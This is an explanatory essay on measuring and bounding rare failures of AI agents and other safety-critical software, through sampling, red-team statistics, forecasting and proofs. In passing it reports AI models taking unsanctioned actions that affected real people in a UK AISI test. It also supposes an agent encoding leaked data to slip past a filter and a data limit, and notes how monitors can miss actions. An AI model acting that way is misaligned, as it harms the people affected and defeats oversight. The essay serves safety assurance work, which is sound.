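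The rate of 1 in 23,500 doesn't show how often the models would do this for customers, because the runs lacked safeguards that Anthropic normally deploys and says would have blocked the behaviour. Rates can also differ greatly between test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately switched internet access on. In nine of them, or 21 percent, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, 13 runs would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such action, though the comparison is loose because the tests differed in other ways too. A failure too rare to find in one population may be common in a part of it, which is the reason for sampling some trajectories more heavily than others.

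### Why a count of deviations hides severity

A reviewer who scores each trajectory as pass or fail gives a leaked first name the same score as a leaked database. Suppose two filters check the same number of trajectories in a quarter. One lets through 900 first names, and the other lets through 99 first names and the database. The second filter's deviation rate is one-ninth of the first's, even though it leaked the database.

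Recording the loss from each deviation doesn't solve the problem, because the largest losses may not be in the sample. Suppose 0.1 percent of trajectories leak a first name, at a cost of $100, and 1 in a million leaks the database, at a cost of $100 million. The average loss per trajectory is then 10 cents from first names and $100 from the database. Database leaks account for 99.9 percent of the average loss, but a sample of 2,995 trajectories has a 99.7 percent chance of containing none.

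Almost every such sample would lead the company to estimate its losses at around 10 cents per trajectory, about a thousandth of the true figure. The remaining 0.3 percent would give an estimate of about $33,000, more than 300 times too high. Over many samples, the estimates average out to the true figure, but a company that draws only one sample will nearly always greatly underestimate its losses.

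The company could assume that every deviation causes the largest possible loss, which is $100 million. If the sample is clean, the deviation rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the average loss is below $100,000 per trajectory. This bound is valid, but it amounts to $100 billion a quarter. Calculating it also requires an upper limit on the loss from one leak, which the company must get from other evidence because a clean sample only bounds how often deviations happen.

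### How much a clean result weighs

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test that finds no failures should change someone's mind. The paper is about safety tests in which testers send a model harmful requests and count its harmful answers, but the mathematics applies to any independent trials.

Kaur compares two hypotheses, as Wald's sequential test does. In the main example, the riskier system fails at rate p and the safer one at half that rate. The chance of n clean results from the riskier system, divided by the chance from the safer one, is

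Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The new odds that the system is the riskier one are the old odds multiplied by Λ. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds. For small p, a clean result provides about 0.72 × n × p bits, where n × p is the average number of failures the riskier system would produce. A clean result is therefore strong evidence only if the riskier system would probably have failed several times.

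The table gives Kaur's figures for 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench. The directions in the last column follow from the formula.

| Failure rate of the riskier system | Weight of a clean result | Weight of a single failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3.78 bits | 2.77 bits, towards the safer system |
| 0.5 percent | 1.88 bits | 0.88 bits, towards the safer system |
| 0.1 percent | 0.38 bits | 0.63 bits, towards the riskier system |
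| 0.01 percent | 0.04 bits | 0.96 bits, towards the riskier system |
| 0.001 percent | 0.004 bits | 1.00 bits, towards the riskier system |

If the riskier system fails on 1 percent of prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds that the tested system is the riskier one by a factor of almost 14. If it fails on 0.001 percent, a clean result leaves those odds practically unchanged, whereas one failure still doubles them. The two results carry equal weight at a failure rate of about 0.13 percent, and Kaur emphasises that the clean result is the stronger evidence above this rate. At 1 percent, for example, the riskier system would fail about five times, so even one failure suggests that the tested system is the safer one, and no failures suggests this more strongly.

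To find the boundary below which no feasible test is informative, Kaur fixes two things in advance. One is τ, the value that Λ must reach for the evidence to count. The other is the largest number of trials that the testers can afford, N_max. Setting Λ equal to τ and solving for the failure rate gives

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N_max × (1 − r))

where r is the safer system's failure rate as a share of the riskier system's, here 0.5. If halving the odds is enough and testers can afford 100,000 independent trials, p_min is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 72,000. For any rarer failure, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds.

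The choice of r makes little difference. If the safer system never failed, the boundary would only move to 1 in 144,000. The limit of 100,000 trials matters more, and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that automation can raise it greatly. But those transcripts came from many kinds of task, so they were not 481 million independent trials of one failure. Even if they had been, the boundary would be about 1 in 350 million, and the database leak, at 1 in a billion, is rarer than that.

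Kaur derives τ from how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the system is unsafe start out even, a clean result must cut those odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials at a failure rate of 1 percent, 9,204 at 0.1 percent and 92,097 at 0.01 percent. The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two harms, so raising that ratio from 100 to a million roughly triples the number. The failure rate matters much more. If a failure does ten times the harm, its tolerable rate is also ten times lower, which alone multiplies the number of trials by ten.

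Kaur calls it an overcorrection to conclude that safety tests are useless. Kaur examines eight published test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. For a harm with a rate of 1 percent, seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5 percent, but none is large enough for a harm with a rate of 0.1 percent. A system with a 0.1 percent rate would pass AdvBench with no failures 59 percent of the time, and the largest suite 12 percent of the time. A system with a 0.01 percent rate would pass the largest suite 81 percent of the time.

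Comparing two models is harder than certifying one. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1 percent failure rate. A test can therefore be large enough to certify a model but too small to show that it is safer than the previous one.

The boundary applies when testers wait for a failure to occur. They can also try to provoke one, and Kaur extends the formula to cover such attempts. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If the attack fails, that result provides 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If the team would succeed against 90 percent of both, its failure provides no evidence. These percentages are illustrative, and a company would have to measure the first on a system it knows is unsafe.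 It must also count a whole campaign as one trial, because attempts are not independent when the attacker learns from each one.

Kaur assumes the failure rates instead of measuring them. The paper also finds that the prompts in two popular tests don't resemble ordinary users' requests, so a clean result on those tests doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate in real use without a further assumption. A random sample of last quarter's trajectories avoids this mismatch because it comes from real use, but the boundary still applies to it.

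### Software for aircraft

Aircraft software engineers had reached the same limit decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined a requirement that a system have at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of about 114 years to produce the first failure.

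Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked at ways to reduce the testing needed, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, removing bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs were fixed, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear.

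Another way was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, the system fails about 3 times in a trillion. Testers can measure each version's failure rate and calculate the system's rate from it.

But the multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and checking that means measuring how often they fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, any two fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely contain no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. When other researchers tested 27 versions of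 one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

Rare failures can also escape sampling when a company stacks several controls on its agent. If a filter misses 1 leak in 1,000 and a limit on outgoing data also misses 1 in 1,000, the two together miss 1 in a million only if they fail independently. A sample large enough to measure each control's miss rate is far too small to show that their failures are independent.

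Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly, because testers can simulate a very long period of use in much less time. For a system with one input a day and tests that take a tenth of a second, 1.32 years of testing would be enough. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, but fast testing could help with a coded refund gate, which acts 56 times a day and takes almost no time to test. It would not help much with the filter, because someone has to judge whether each message contains personal data.

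They concluded that the industry had to either lower its reliability requirements to a level that tests can confirm or stop trying to establish reliability by experiment. Later writers have mostly agreed about the limit. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is a little more hopeful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* demonstrates that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though Ashmore considers it unlikely to be practical in every case.

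### Self-driving cars

The best-known version of the argument is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016), which calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
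|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a rate above the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show that the cars are 20 percent better than people | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

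The first row applies the clean-sample formula to miles instead of trajectories. The second is larger because an estimate that precise requires driving until about 96 deaths have occurred. The distance in the third row grows as the difference in safety between the cars and human drivers shrinks, reaching 215 billion miles if the cars are only 5 percent better.

As in Kaur's analysis, a feasible sample can measure the rate of common harms but not of rare ones. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, the absence of deaths ruled out only fatality rates more than about 210 times the rate for human drivers.

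Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They called for other methods, such as simulation, and for pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. They warned that even these may not show that the cars are safe before the public can use them.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor asked why the calculation assumes only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and a widely used AI agent could build up a record even faster. But those cars would already be on public roads, and at the human fatality rate about 96 people would die while the fleet collected the evidence. The cars would also have to stay the same for 14 years, but the model behind an agent may be replaced within three months.

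AI developers therefore base their arguments about catastrophic risks mostly on other kinds of evidence. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of that case for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

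## Sampling more heavily where failures are likelier

A company usually has some idea where its filter is likely to fail. For example, an agent is more likely to leak personal data when a customer asks about someone else's account than when they ask about opening hours. Reviewers who concentrate on risky trajectories will find more leaks, but the company may still be unable to claim a lower leak rate.

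### Finding failures and bounding their rate

Suppose the quarter's 1,000,000 trajectories contain 298 leaks. A model has marked 20,000 trajectories as risky, and these contain 200 of the leaks, a rate of 1 percent. The other 980,000 contain 98 leaks, a rate of 0.01 percent. A random sample of 6,000 from the whole million contains about two leaks on average and has a 17 percent chance of containing none. A random sample of 6,000 from the risky group contains about 60.

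The risky sample is far more useful for repairing the filter. But if reviewers read those 6,000 trajectories and find no leaks, they learn nothing about the other 980,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats finding rare events and estimating how often they occur as separate tasks, which it calls exploration and estimation.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming reveals where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is. Collections of incidents don't show this probability either. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 events involving AI agents. Of the 336 in which a generative system acted, 24 percent caused actual harm, but they warn that this share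 depends on what the registry collects and doesn't measure the risk of using agents.

*Partition testing does not inspire confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1988) compared random testing with partition testing, which divides a program's inputs into groups and tries some from each. Partitioning worked better only when the groups closely matched the expected faults and there was a good chance of a failure. When every test passed, partitioning did little to increase confidence.

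### Splitting the trajectories by risk

In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. Strata can be model versions or dates, but here they are levels of risk. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 trajectories from the risky group and 3,000 from the rest, and find no leaks. The upper bound on the leak rate is 0.1 percent in each group, or about 20 leaks among the 20,000 risky trajectories and 980 among the others.

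| 6,000 reviews without a leak | Bound for the risky group | Bound for the others | Bound for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all trajectories | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 3,000 from each group | 20 | 980 | 980 |
| All from the risky group | 10 | None | None |

Each bound in the table holds with 95 percent confidence on its own. A Bonferroni correction for claiming both at once raises the bounds after 3,000 reviews in each group to about 25 and 1,205.

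For the total alone, the company doesn't need to add the two bounds. A leak in the risky group has a 15 percent chance of being in the sample, and a leak in the large group has a 0.3 percent chance. If the groups contain D₁ and D₂ leaks, the chance that both samples are clean is about

0.85^D₁ × 0.997^D₂

For any total, this chance is highest when all the leaks are in the large group, and it falls below 5 percent at about 980 leaks. The upper bound on total leaks therefore depends on the group with the smallest share of trajectories reviewed. Even if reviewers read all 20,000 risky trajectories, the bound would be about 980. Without other evidence, no uneven plan gives a smaller upper bound than a simple random sample of the same size.

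Other evidence can lower the bound for the quarter. If permission logs show that the agent had no access to other customers' data in the 980,000 trajectories, it could not have leaked any there, and the bound drops to 20.

Splitting by risk also helps when a leak can do more harm in one group than in another. Suppose the agent can reach payment details only in the risky trajectories, and each leak of them costs the company $10,000. After 6,000 clean reviews of trajectories chosen at random, there could still be 500 leaks of payment details, costing $5 million. After 3,000 clean reviews in each group, the worst case is 20 leaks, costing $200,000.

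The PCAOB says that auditors may be able to use a smaller sample if they divide the items into similar groups. This is true when the aim is to estimate the total. With the leak rates in the example, an estimate from 6,000 random reviews has a standard error of about 223 leaks. The best split, with about 1,000 reviews in the risky group and 5,000 in the other, reduces this to 152. Random sampling would need nearly 13,000 reviews to do the same. The best split samples risky trajectories at only about 10 times the rate of the others, even though they are 100 times as likely to contain a leak, because the optimal sampling rate grows with the square root of the leak rate.

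The PCAOB requires that every item have a chance of selection, so the company can't leave out the large group just because it seems safe. If the risk-scoring model puts some leaks in the wrong group, the plan becomes less efficient, but the bounds remain valid because reviewers sample both groups at random.

### Weighting the results

Importance sampling extends this idea by letting every trajectory have its own chance of selection. Let p(x) be the probability of trajectory x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the sampling scheme. Let h(x) be 1 if the trajectory contains a leak and 0 if it doesn't. After n draws, the estimated leak rate is

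(1/n) × sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Each trajectory's weight is p/q, its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability under the sampling scheme. A trajectory that the scheme selects ten times as often as it occurs in ordinary use therefore counts a tenth as much.

Suppose half of 6,000 draws come from the risky group, which makes up 2 percent of traffic. Each risky trajectory has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and every other trajectory has a weight of 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. If reviewers find 30 leaks, all in the risky group, the estimated leak rate is 30 × 0.04/6,000, or 0.02 percent, which is 200 leaks in the quarter. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.5 percent, or 5,000 leaks.

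Sampling one leak from the large group would raise the estimate from 200 to 527. That group actually contains 98 leaks, but 74 percent of such samples include none of them. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many samples, but most individual samples give an estimate that is too low.

### Sampling from a less safe agent

Weighting is more powerful when testers can generate new runs, because they can make the agent more likely to fail. Suppose an agent leaks data by attaching the wrong customer's file in 1 run in 100,000, and testers alter it so that each leaking run becomes 10,000 times as likely. The altered agent then leaks in 1 run in 10. In 1,000 runs, testers see about 100 leaks, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimated leak rate for the original agent is 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would take 100,000 runs to produce one leak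 on average.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method to estimate how often language models answer a harmful request. They made each model less safe by adding a vector to its internal activations. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead. They tested their method on more than 300 text events, such as particular words appearing, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

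The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered agent fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original agent also pastes another customer's details into its reply in 4 runs in 100,000, so its true leak rate is 5 in 100,000. The altered agent does this in only 1 run in a million. In 99.9 percent of tests with 1,000 runs, no pasted leak appears, and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining 0.1 percent, one pasted leak with a weight of 40 raises the estimate to about 4 percent, 800 times the true rate.

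Testers would get no warning of this, because the 100 attachment leaks all have the same weight, which makes the estimate look very stable. For this reason, Yang and colleagues say that testers can't use the weights they observe to certify that the altered model covers the failures they haven't observed. If the altered agent never pastes details, the estimate is too low no matter how many runs the testers make.

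A partial remedy is to keep some ordinary sampling. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a certification company's article about robots and vehicles, recommends this as a "defensive mixture". If half the runs come from the original agent, no weight can exceed 2, so one surprising leak can't push the estimate to 4 percent. But 500 ordinary runs have only a 2 percent chance of including a pasted leak. If they include none, the upper bound on the rate of leaks that the altered agent never produces is 0.6 percent, the same as after any 500 clean runs.

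DNV reports tighter bounds than ordinary testing gave in simulations of a car's cruise control and a drone. In the cruise-control test, failures lay in a small region near the edge of the conditions that engineers had judged safe, so testers could map that region first. DNV calls the resulting guarantee conditional because it depends on the simulator and the assumed mix of operating conditions. Such a region would be harder to map for an agent that writes free text. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test set for AI agents, involve an attacker, whereas Kumar and colleagues' registry includes 92 safety failures without one.

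Long trajectories add another difficulty because the weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios for every token. If the original agent is 1 percent more likely than the altered one to produce each token, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. Angell and colleagues studied single replies and left agents to future work. Yang and colleagues motivated their method with agents but tested it on two small language models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the unaltered model and spend more of the budget on continuing the partial outputs that seem most likely to end in a failure.

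These methods also estimate a different quantity from the one in the company's attestation. Angell's and Yang's teams both measure the failure rate for a fixed prompt, and small changes in wording can change that rate greatly. For one question about belittling people, Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer. The worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. The company would have to repeat the estimate over a random sample of real customer requests. Even then, it would learn how the agent tends to behave, not how many leaks occurred last quarter.

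### Counting warning events

A disaster often requires several things to go wrong, and the earlier ones are more common. Suppose a leak of the customer database has to get past the filter and then past a limit on how much data the agent can send. When the filter fails and the limit holds, nobody is harmed, but the company has a warning. The rate of disasters is

rate of filter failures × chance that the limit then fails too

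Suppose the limit stopped all 40 such leaks last quarter. By the clean-sample formula, this shows only that the limit fails less than 7.2 percent of the time, so the bound on disasters is 40 × 0.072, or about 3 a quarter. The company could have reached the same bound without counting warnings, because the rule of three also gives 3 a quarter after one quarter without a disaster.

Warnings become useful when the company can test the second safeguard separately. If it stages 3,000 leaks of invented data and the limit stops them all, the limit's failure rate is below 0.1 percent. Multiplying this by 40 warnings a quarter gives 0.04 disasters a quarter, or one in 25 quarters. Both factors are uncertain, so a careful company would use a 97.5 percent bound for each. These bounds are about 54 warnings and 0.12 percent, which give one disaster in about 15 quarters. To show this by waiting for disasters,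 the company would need about 45 quarters without one.

The calculation assumes that the limit stops real leaks as reliably as staged ones. This is wrong if whatever defeats the filter can also defeat the limit. For example, an agent might encode the data in a form that neither recognises. If 1 in 50 of the leaks that get past the filter also get past the limit for this reason, the company should expect 0.8 disasters a quarter, 20 times its estimate of 0.04. It might not notice at first, because there is a 45 percent chance that 40 leaks in a row would include none of this kind. Butler and Finelli found the same independence problem with multiple versions of aircraft software.

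A change in the number of warnings is also ambiguous. If the number falls from 40 to 10, the filter may have improved, or the limit may have stopped catching leaks. The company can find out which happened by continuing to stage leaks.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating near misses as data about the health of a deployment and making them easy to report. But organisations can also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. After 40 harmless filter failures, for example, staff may come to see such failures as normal. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers face the same organisational pressures that preceded the Challenger disaster and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

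Researchers can build a longer chain of intermediate events. Eshra and colleagues measured how often a prompt makes a model produce an extremely long answer. Their method finds the prompts that produce the longest answers, searches for similar prompts that produce longer ones, and repeats until the answers reach the target length. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the final probability, so five steps with a chance of 1 in 10 each give 1 in 100,000. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

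The method also needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure. Answer length can serve as one, but recording only whether a leak occurred doesn't show how close the other runs came. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates how often users get around a model's safety training, notes that no natural score exists for that problem and learns one from data. Yang and colleagues suggest using a step that must happen before the failure, such as issuing a delete command when the failure is an agent deleting data without permission.

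### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. The method measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model fails when it answers that prompt, rather than counting failures. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure will probably produce none in a single test, but it is still riskier than one with a 1 in a million chance.

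The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a sample of prompts from the expected use and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the riskiest of n prompts.

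Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 prompt in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has moved from −6 to −4, a third of the way to zero. The straight line implies that each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts will move it a third of the remaining distance.

| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability at least | Source |
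|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, one of which gives a straight line on this scale.

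Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

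Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword. They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in multiple-choice questions, but these answers may not match what an agent does with real tools. No test had a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than its evaluation.

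A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), describes a more serious weakness. The forecast depends on the line staying straight far beyond the measured prompts, and on the sample including the kinds of prompt that carry the highest risk. If a high-risk kind occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a sample of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing none, but a million prompts would contain about 100.

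Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that the reply began with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. They fit the line to only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, so a larger sample might give better forecasts.

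Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risks follow the line. They tried this on a simulated agent that must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15 percent of the grids contained many traps, so a sample of 96 grids usually included none. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and also made the worst outcome less bad. They believe this is the first use of the forecasting method outside language-model behaviour, but an agent on a grid is still very different from one that handles refunds. They also warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

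Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate each prompt's probability of a harmful answer, which improved the method's inputs. They then accurately predicted the worst risk among unseen prompts, but the unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the one they measured.

For the company's attestation, a forecast is more useful as a warning than as a certificate. If the forecast suggests that one of next quarter's requests will have a 1 in 60 chance of causing a database leak, the company has good reason to fix the agent first. A low forecast is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because the method gives no confidence level and can't account for a kind of request that the sample missed.

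## Combining samples with proofs, searches and tests of parts

A company can support claims about much rarer failures if it combines its samples with other evidence. It can prove that most cases are safe, search through the runs an agent might produce, test a dangerous task one stage at a time, or rely on several controls instead of one. Each method can greatly reduce the testing needed, but depends on an assumption that the tests can't fully confirm.

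### Proving most cases safe

Suppose the company wants to show that its agent leaks personal data in fewer than 1 in a million trajectories. Sampling alone takes about 3 million trajectories without a leak. Now suppose the company can prove that no leak was possible in 99 percent of trajectories, because the agent had no access to other customers' data. Every leak must then come from the remaining 1 percent, so the overall rate is below 1 in a million if the rate among those trajectories is below 1 in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 trajectories from the remaining 1 percent, all without a leak.

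Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the general formula. If w is the share of cases without a proof and τ is the failure rate to rule out, the number of clean runs needed at 95 percent confidence is

n ≈ 3w/τ

For a target failure rate of 1 in a billion, a proof that covers all but 0.1 percent of cases reduces the number of runs needed from 3 billion to 3 million. If the unproved share w is no larger than the target τ, the company needs no runs, because the overall failure rate would meet the target even if every unproved case failed.

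Reviewers must draw all the trajectories from the unproved part. If they sampled from the whole population, only 1 in 100 trajectories would fall in that part, and they would again have to read 3 million.

The proof doesn't cover 10,000 of the million trajectories the support agent produced in a finished quarter. A leak rate of 1 in a million would mean a single leak that quarter, so reviewers would have to read 9,500 of those 10,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Without the proof, they would have to read 950,000. A claim about future trajectories requires the full 30,000 unproved trajectories, which the agent would take nine months to produce.

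Ray and Thakkar built a tool called DiSE that applies this idea to ordinary computer programs. It groups the possible inputs into regions by the branches they follow through the program, then uses a solver, which is software that checks logical formulas, to prove that every input in a region gives the same result. It samples only from regions where the solver can't prove this. In their illustration, a safety monitor can have a fault only on inputs of 50 or above. These inputs make up about 0.57 percent of normal use, so one run in that region gives about as much evidence as 175 ordinary runs.

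In one experiment, DiSE needed about 520 runs to decide whether an event's rate was above or below a limit. When the true rate was within 0.05 percentage points of the limit, ordinary sampling had not decided after 200,000 runs. But on 126 benchmark programs, DiSE gave the narrower interval for 64 and ordinary sampling for 62. Combining the methods helps most when failures are rare and confined to regions that the program's branches separate. The savings for a target of 1 in a billion come from a calculation rather than an experiment.

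The company must know w to use the formula. It can count the unproved trajectories for a finished quarter, but it has to estimate their share for future quarters. If it assumes 1 percent and the share turns out to be 3 percent, the upper bound on the failure rate triples.

The proof must also hold for the real system. If the agent could reach other customers' data in 1 in 10,000 of the supposedly safe trajectories, and leaked it each time, the leak rate would be about 100 times the target. Sampling is a weak check on this, since 3,000 clean trajectories from the proved part rule out only rates of 0.1 percent or more.

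### What a proof can cover

A proof needs a precise rule, so it suits the refund gate better than the filter. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing agents' permissions. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked key properties of the code that enforces those permissions. In the main example, an agent may send a public summary of a private report to one person, once. The code compares the recipient with the address in a directory and uses up the permission before the message goes out, so the agent can't send it again even if the first attempt fails. Each approval covers one exact call, so a refund gate built this way would not accept a $700 approval for a $900 refund, or accept the same approval twice.

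The company must still trust or test several things that the proofs don't cover. These include the code that translates the policy and passes calls to the checker, and whether each tool does only what it declares. The checker confirms that an approval exists, but not that the approver judged correctly. It also can't enforce a rule that the company forgot to write, such as one on split payments.

The company also has to check each change to the policy, because small changes can have surprising effects. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent with two single-use permissions, one to delete object B and one to delete object A. The software tries the B permission first. If someone widens that permission to cover either object, the agent can delete A twice. Deleting A first also uses up the widened permission, so the agent can no longer delete B.

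*Tether* (2026) describes another system for enforcing policies on agents. The system uses Lean to prove that a policy prevents certain violations in action sequences of any length. A language model tries to write the proof, and Lean checks it. Unlike a sample, the proof covers sequences that no agent has yet produced.

*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into verified gates on tool calls, but it doesn't cover policies about what an agent may say. The paper also points out that VeriGuard, an earlier system, verifies its policy code in advance but relies on a language model during each run to match the agent's data to the code's inputs. The proof covers only the code, so the company still has to sample the model's decisions.

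A monitor's placement also affects what it can detect. According to *Kairos* (2026), a monitor that checks tool calls covers only the actions the agent declares, so it might miss data sent by a script that the agent runs. Kairos instead monitors everything that enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment. Even then, whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance.

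For leaks of personal data, the most promising plan is to prove which trajectories gave the agent access to other customers' data and then sample the filter's decisions in those trajectories.

### Searching an agent's possible runs

An agent can respond to the same request in many ways because the model picks each token at random from a set of likely ones. Suppose the agent leaks data only after five particular choices, each with a 1 in 10 chance. Ordinary testing would produce the leak about once in 100,000 runs, but a search can select those five choices directly.

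*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search of this kind, called BOA. The user fixes the model, its settings for random choices, the request, the test environment and a language model that judges whether a run is unsafe. BOA then builds a tree of possible runs.

1. It extends the agent's response four tokens at a time, following up to ten different continuations at each point.
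2. The judge scores the results. BOA tries a variety of openings first, then concentrates on the branches that look most dangerous.
3. When a response ends in a tool call, the test environment executes the call, and BOA starts a new tree from the result.
4. BOA drops branches that are far less likely than a typical response of the same length. The user decides in advance how much less likely they must be.

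The safety score is the total probability of the safe runs above this limit, divided by the total probability of all runs above it. Suppose the runs above the limit have a total probability of 60 percent, of which 57 points are safe and 3 are unsafe. The score is 57/60, or 0.95. The other 40 percent is made up of runs that are individually too unlikely to count. The agent's chance of an unsafe run could therefore be anywhere from 3 percent, if all of those runs are safe, to 43 percent, if none are. Because the score leaves these runs out, even a perfect score of 1 after a complete search doesn't prove that the agent is safe. If the search runs out of time, BOA estimates the unfinished branches from a few random continuations.

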